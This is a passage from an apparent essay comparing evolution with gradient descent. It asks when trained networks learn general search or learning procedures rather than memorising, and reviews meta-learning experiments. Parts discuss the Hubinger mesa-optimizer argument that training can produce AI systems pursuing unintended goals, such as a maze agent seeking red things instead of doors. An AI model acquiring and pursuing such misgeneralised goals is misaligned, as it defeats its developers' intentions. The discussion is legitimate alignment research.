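where f is the size of the data divided by the network's capacity. If the data would fill half of the capacity, memorising takes about 3,100 passes. If it would fill a tenth, it takes about 37. In a network with little room to spare, the general rule wins because memorising is so slow. In a large network, memorising speeds up more than generalising does, and usually finishes first. So a limit on capacity can favour general solutions well before the network runs out of room.

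The formula comes from one type of small network and one kind of task, and the size at which the two times crossed only approximately matched the size at which grokking began. Song and Ye also extrapolated the formula to predict that no size of network would consistently memorise first with more than about 168 hours, and none did at 197 or 199 hours.

A built-in bias toward simple functions or a shortage of capacity does not necessarily favour search. A network that has to answer in one pass may need separate parts for each repeated step, as a Boolean circuit does, so a search procedure that can be written as a short computer program could be a complicated function for the network to represent.

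### Whether a fixed amount of computation rules out search

Some AI safety researchers have used this difference to argue that gradient descent will rarely produce systems that search. They accept that evolution favoured short descriptions because of the genomic bottleneck. Human programmers favour them too, since short programs are easier to write and check, but short programs can be slow. Shuffling a list until it happens to be in order, for example, is one of the shortest ways to sort it and also one of the slowest. Gradient descent looks for the weights that make the best use of a network whose size and amount of computation are fixed in advance, so a shorter description has no advantage.

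Search then has to compete with other uses of the same computation. If every chess position had 30 legal moves, looking one move ahead would mean judging 30 positions, and looking three moves ahead would mean judging 27,000. A network that answers in a single pass might play better by using its whole capacity to judge the current position. The researchers therefore expect trained networks to contain large collections of rules of thumb, except on tasks with few patterns to exploit, such as finding a way through random mazes. They limit this claim to search, because a system can pursue a goal without comparing alternatives, as a thermostat does when it responds to the gap between the actual and the desired temperature.

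The argument assumes that networks have weights to spare, which is true only of some. The network that Shuvaev and colleagues trained on photographs had about 1.4 million weights. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could have stored the correct labels of all 50,000 training images about 30 times over. Language models don't have weights to spare, as the V4 figures show, so their training probably does reward ways of saving space.

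The assumption of fixed computation has also weakened. Many recent models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and can spend more computation on harder problems. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash does worse than V4-Pro on tests of knowledge, which it attributes to Flash having fewer weights, but that Flash achieves comparable results on reasoning tasks when given a larger thinking budget. As with Jones's Hex players, extra computation at run time can make up for a smaller or less trained network. Each step still uses a fixed amount of computation, but over many steps the model could try several approaches, compare them and go back, using its own text as a record.

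Defenders of the original argument reply that search need not mean listing every possibility. People solving a hard problem spend most of their time on smaller problems, analogies and useful abstractions, and may consider only a few dozen complete solutions. Many of these techniques work on a wide range of problems. Search is also recursive, since the same method can be applied to each part of a problem. A network that learned a general method could therefore use it repeatedly, so training could favour that method even if the network had room for many specialised rules.

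Part of this disagreement is about what counts as search. If search means any general method that takes in a problem and returns a solution, it includes the standard way to solve simultaneous equations, which calculates the answer directly without trying any wrong ones. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer is narrower, and training might well produce general problem-solvers that do little searching in their sense. It is less clear that these would be safer, since a network that had learned to aim for red things could go to the wrong place in a new maze whether or not it compared routes.

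### What one generation and one gradient step can convey

Evolution and gradient descent also differ in how fast they can add information. By the bound calculated earlier, selection in a population of 10,000 can add at most 600 bits per generation. The weights after a gradient step depend only on the old weights and the current batch of examples, so the step cannot add more information about the world than the batch contains.

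In their experiments with random strings, Morris and colleagues trained networks for a million steps on batches of 2,048 strings, each batch containing about 1.4 million bits. The network with 6.86 million weights stored 25 million bits, an average of only 25 bits per step. This average understates how fast gradient descent can store information, because the network was trained on the same strings repeatedly and could hold only a fixed amount.

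Suppose that each step of V4-Pro's training used 100 million tokens. Training would then take 330,000 steps, each supplying up to about 370 million bits. Storing 3.6 bits in each weight would require an average of about 17 million bits per step, nearly 30,000 times evolution's 600 bits per generation. The batch size is only an illustration, but with a batch ten times smaller, the average would still be thousands of times evolution's.

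This difference affects the trade-off between ready-made responses and search. In one version of Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, each further bit of search takes more of the budget than the last. With ten situations, raising the budget from 1,000 bits to a million leaves the best amount of search at 50 bits, but the ready-made response to each situation grows from 75 bits to nearly 100,000. A fast optimizer can prepare for a small number of situations so thoroughly that search adds almost nothing. But a language model meets far more than ten situations, and with 10,000 of them and the same million bits, the best choice in the toy model is to use the whole budget for search.

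Another reason evolution may favour general abilities more strongly is that selection acts on a mutation's combined effects on everything an animal does over its life. Gradient descent computes which changes would improve the answer to each example, then averages them, so it could accumulate many small adjustments that each help with only a few examples. However, adjustments that help one example and harm others tend to cancel out, while those that help many add up. Training on long tasks also makes gradient descent more like evolution, because a single score may then depend on thousands of the model's intermediate steps.

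Gradient descent might be better than evolution at assembling complicated mechanisms. A new mutation usually has to be useful by itself before selection can spread it. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights at once, so it can improve several parts of a mechanism together. But it follows the local slope of the error, and that slope doesn't lead towards a search procedure that is useless until complete.

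### Two conclusions from the same difference

When Alexander asked Yudkowsky how evolution differs from gradient descent, Yudkowsky pointed to the size of the information bottleneck. He said that anything innate in humans had to fit into about 7.5 megabytes, and that evolution built it slowly out of parts that were already there. Empathy is his example. Our ancestors benefited from doing favours for one another, and their brains could already predict other people by imagining being them. A small change that made them feel some of what they imagined would have been a simple way to work out what others wanted. Yudkowsky sees no reason why gradient descent on a much larger network would find the same solution, so he concludes that we should not expect training to give an AI human morals.

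Readers of the conversation questioned how much of this depends on the 7.5-megabyte figure. The bottleneck hardly depends on it, since a list of the brain's connections would not fit even if the whole genome described the wiring. But no estimate of the bottleneck's size can establish which motives will pass through it. The story about empathy is plausible, but the numbers are not evidence for or against it.

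Another objection is that two systems with the same initial wiring, learning rules and experiences would develop in the same way, whether evolution or an engineer had produced them. On Byrnes's reading, people could in principle work out those 7.5 megabytes of instructions and write them into the training code. The bottleneck would then help, because there would be relatively little to write. Yudkowsky's point still holds for ordinary training, which does not include those instructions and uses data very different from a child's experiences.

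Other researchers start from similar differences and reject the evolutionary analogy altogether. They stress that nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, unless it can teach others. A brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years. On this view, humans advanced so quickly because culture preserved some of what each generation learned. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would accumulate knowledge about 100,000 times faster than evolution. Gradient descent already stores what a network learns in its weights, so these researchers see no reason to expect a similar jump when a trained network starts to learn for itself.

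They apply the same reasoning to goals. Evolution built brains that train themselves on their own reward signals, such as sweetness, and had no way to correct an individual during its life, so it is unsurprising that people want things other than to spread their genes. AI developers choose the training signal directly and can intervene at any time. Each human brain also trains afresh on the world it is born into, unlike a model that finishes training in one environment and then moves to another. They conclude that human evolution is no evidence about whether AI systems will acquire goals of their own.

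That conclusion is too strong. The differences undermine predictions that rely on features AI training lacks, such as the genome's limited capacity or the loss of everything learned in each life. But Hubinger and colleagues' argument that varied environments favour systems that optimize at run time doesn't rely on either. Their example of an agent that seeks red things instead of doors needs only a training signal that fails to distinguish the two, which can happen even when developers control the signal. Some of the differences are also shrinking. A model that works for hours on a task, adapts to what it finds and then loses its context has something like a lifetime, and if developers score only the finished task, the outer loop gets one score for that whole lifetime.

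## Experiments on when networks learn instead of memorizing

Researchers can reduce the information an artificial network inherits, or widen the range of tasks it is trained on, and then check whether training produces a network that learns. The most direct tests of the genomic bottleneck reduce the inherited information. Several of them use agents that inherit rules for learning instead of finished connections.

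### Sharing learning rules between connections

Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, evolved such rules for a simulated racing car and a four-legged walker. Each agent started life with random connection strengths and adjusted them as it moved. The rules were Hebbian, meaning that the change in a connection depends on the activity of the two neurons it joins:

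Δw = η (A oᵢoⱼ + B oᵢ + C oⱼ + D).

Here oᵢ and oⱼ are the activities of the sending and receiving neurons. The outer loop set the five numbers η, A, B, C and D separately for every connection. The walkers learned to walk within a single lifetime. They could also cope with leg damage not seen during evolution, which networks with fixed weights could not.

This outer loop passed on five numbers per connection, whereas an ordinary trained network has only one. The agents had to learn because each life began with random weights, so the outer loop could not pass on a finished network.

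A separate rule for each connection can still store something close to a ready-made answer. If A, B and C are zero and D is positive, the connection grows at a steady rate whatever the agent experiences. Palm, Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning*, suspected that many of the evolved rules worked this way. They expected a small set of shared rules would have to be more general, so they cut the number of rules and let the outer loop choose which rule each connection used. They trained walkers on four bodies and tested them on a fifth whose front legs were 50% longer.

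| Network | Score, normal body | Score, unseen longer front legs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 1,545 | 202 |
| Recurrent network | 1,097 | 314 |
| One rule per connection | 928 | 364 |
| One rule per 128 connections | 0 | 0 |
| One rule for the whole network | −1 | Not tested |

The networks with shared rules did not walk at all. Of the other three designs, the networks with fixed weights did best on the normal body and worst on the new one, although scores on the new body varied too much to rank the three with confidence.

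Palm and colleagues attribute the low score to the difficulty of searching for good rules. It is hard to improve a rule before knowing which connections use it, and hard to assign connections to rules that do not work yet. The outer loop barely changed the initial assignments. A different optimizer raised the score on the normal body to 555, still far below the 928 for separate rules.

The shared version did not have a smaller genome either. With M rules, each connection needed M numbers for the probability of using each one, so having more than five rules made the genome larger than it was without sharing. The researchers acknowledge that they limited the number of rules, not the information needed to describe an agent. The experiment is therefore a poor test of the bottleneck.

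In parallel work that Palm and colleagues discuss, Pedersen and Risi avoided the problem by starting with one rule per connection. At intervals during evolution, they grouped similar rules and replaced each group with a single rule. This reduced the number of rules from 12,288 to 384 without requiring more generations. Each rule has five numbers, so the count of evolved numbers fell from 61,440 to 1,920. The resulting walkers were also more robust across 30 altered bodies.

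This is the best evidence from Hebbian agents that a narrower outer loop makes learning more general. But the 1,920 numbers leave out the record of which connection uses which rule. Choosing one of 384 rules takes about 8.6 bits, so 12,288 connections need about 105,000 bits, several times more than the rules themselves at 16 bits per number. A real genome would have to shorten that record too, perhaps by tying rules to types of neuron. Evolution also started here with the full set of rules, so the result does not show that it would have found the small set if it had been limited to one from the start. Hamidi and colleagues had a milder form of this difficulty when they used a small network to generate the wiring between modules. Depending on their random starting values, some of these generators took much longer than others to begin improving, while directly trained networks were far less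 sensitive to their starting values.

### One learning procedure for every connection

Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It*, took sharing much further by replacing every weight in a network with a tiny recurrent network that had its own memory. The tiny networks all shared about 2,400 numbers, while their memories together held about 257,200. Each one received signals from the layer before it and error information from the output, so the shared numbers determined both how the whole network computed and how it learned.

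The outer loop was an evolutionary search. It scored each candidate by its total error on 500 handwritten digits, so mistakes made while learning counted. The network started from random memories and saw the digits one at a time. No gradient descent took place within a lifetime.

The evolved procedure learned new digits faster than gradient descent when both saw one example at a time. It also learned to classify clothing, which it had never encountered in the outer loop. Other versions learned artificial data that shared no structure with the training images. An ordinary recurrent network trained the same way learned digits but did badly on clothing.

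The compression argument predicts this result. A set of 2,400 numbers shared by every connection cannot record that a particular pixel matters for a particular digit, so it has to store a procedure. However, the ordinary recurrent network differed from the weight-sharing one in both its number of inherited weights and its memory. With N neurons, an ordinary recurrent network has roughly N² weights but only N activities in which to store what it learns, so a network of 500 neurons would have about 250,000 weights and 500 activities. Its failure could come from having too many inherited weights or too little memory. Kirsch and Schmidhuber also say that other ways of regularizing the network might work as well as sharing.

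The walker that shared one rule across its whole network could not move. The difference may be that its rule had five numbers and no information about reward or error during life, while the tiny networks had 2,400 numbers, a memory and an error signal. Limiting how many numbers the outer loop sets can help only if those numbers can still specify a useful learner.

### Replacing the bottleneck with variety

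Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, tested whether many tasks could replace the shared numbers. They used an ordinary transformer. For each task, they multiplied all the images of handwritten digits by a new random grid of numbers and shuffled the labels, so that a 3 might be labelled 7. The transformer read a series of images with their labels and had to classify the next image. Its weights, which correspond to the genome, changed only in the outer loop.

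The outcome depended on the number of tasks. With few tasks, the transformer memorised each one and classified the first image of a task as well as the last. With more, it improved as it read, but only on tasks from training, because it was using the examples to identify which known task it was facing. With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network, it learned scrambled tasks it had never seen, and could also learn to classify clothing.

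The researchers compared this network with other methods by showing each one 99 labelled examples and testing it on the 100th. All the methods except plain gradient descent had been through an outer loop on scrambled digits.

| Method | Digits | Clothing | Japanese characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no sharing between connections | 73.7% | 62.2% | 53.4% |
| Shared procedure of Kirsch and Schmidhuber | 79.0% | 68.5% | 54.7% |
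| Ordinary recurrent network | 25.4% | 28.1% | 18.1% |
| Gradient descent, one example at a time | 70.3% | 50.8% | 37.9% |

Sharing still added between one and six percentage points, but the transformer did nearly as well without it. A learner can therefore transfer to new kinds of data without a narrow outer loop. Lange and Sprekeler had already shown this for a much simpler kind of learning, using gambling networks.

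The effect of network size is even harder to reconcile with the idea that tight limits produce learners, because small transformers did not learn to learn. When Kirsch and colleagues compared several types of network, the amount of memory available while reading the examples was the best predictor of success, and the number of weights mattered less. Networks of different types performed similarly when their memories were the same size, which suggests that the ordinary recurrent network failed at least partly because it had too little memory.

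Variety also made training harder. Progress could stall, in one case for about 35,000 training steps, before the error suddenly dropped. More tasks lengthened the stall, and with too many the network was still stuck when training ended. Larger batches of tasks shortened the stall, as did making one task much more common than the rest, which gave the network something easy to memorise before it learned the general method. A world in which every life is completely different may favour learners in principle but give an optimizer too little that is easy to learn first.

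### Counting the tasks a network will store

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used a problem for which they could calculate the best possible answer. A task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The transformer sees pairs of inputs x and outputs y, where

y = w · x + noise,

and predicts the output for the next input. It sees up to 16 pairs. The researchers drew a fixed number of tasks at random, used those same tasks throughout training, and generated fresh pairs every time.

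Two strategies are optimal under different assumptions. If the training tasks are the only ones that exist, the best strategy is to store all of them, check how well each fits the pairs seen so far, and average them with the best-fitting ones counting most. If any list of eight numbers is possible, the best strategy is a standard formula called ridge regression:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy.

Here ŵ is the estimate of the hidden list, X and y hold the inputs and outputs seen so far, σ² is the amount of noise, and I is the identity matrix. The formula stays the same length as tasks are added, while the stored strategy needs eight more numbers for each task. Both strategies use the input-output pairs, so both count as learning in a weak sense. In terms of the maze example, the stored strategy is like inheriting fifty maps and working out which maze one is in, while the formula is like inheriting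 a general procedure.

With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer closely matched the stored strategy and did poorly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, its answers moved towards ridge regression. With 16,384 tasks or fewer, training on more examples of the same tasks brought the network closer to the stored strategy, but with 32,768 or more it brought the network closer to ridge regression, even though storing the tasks would have given a lower training error. In the standard training run with 32,768 tasks, each task came up about 3,900 times.

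The network probably had enough space to store all 32,768 tasks. A transformer of this size has about 1.6 million weights, and the tasks amount to 262,144 numbers. At the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured, the network could store about 22 bits for each number. But it would also have to compare the examples with every stored task in a single pass, and it may not have had enough computation for that.

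Earlier I̶
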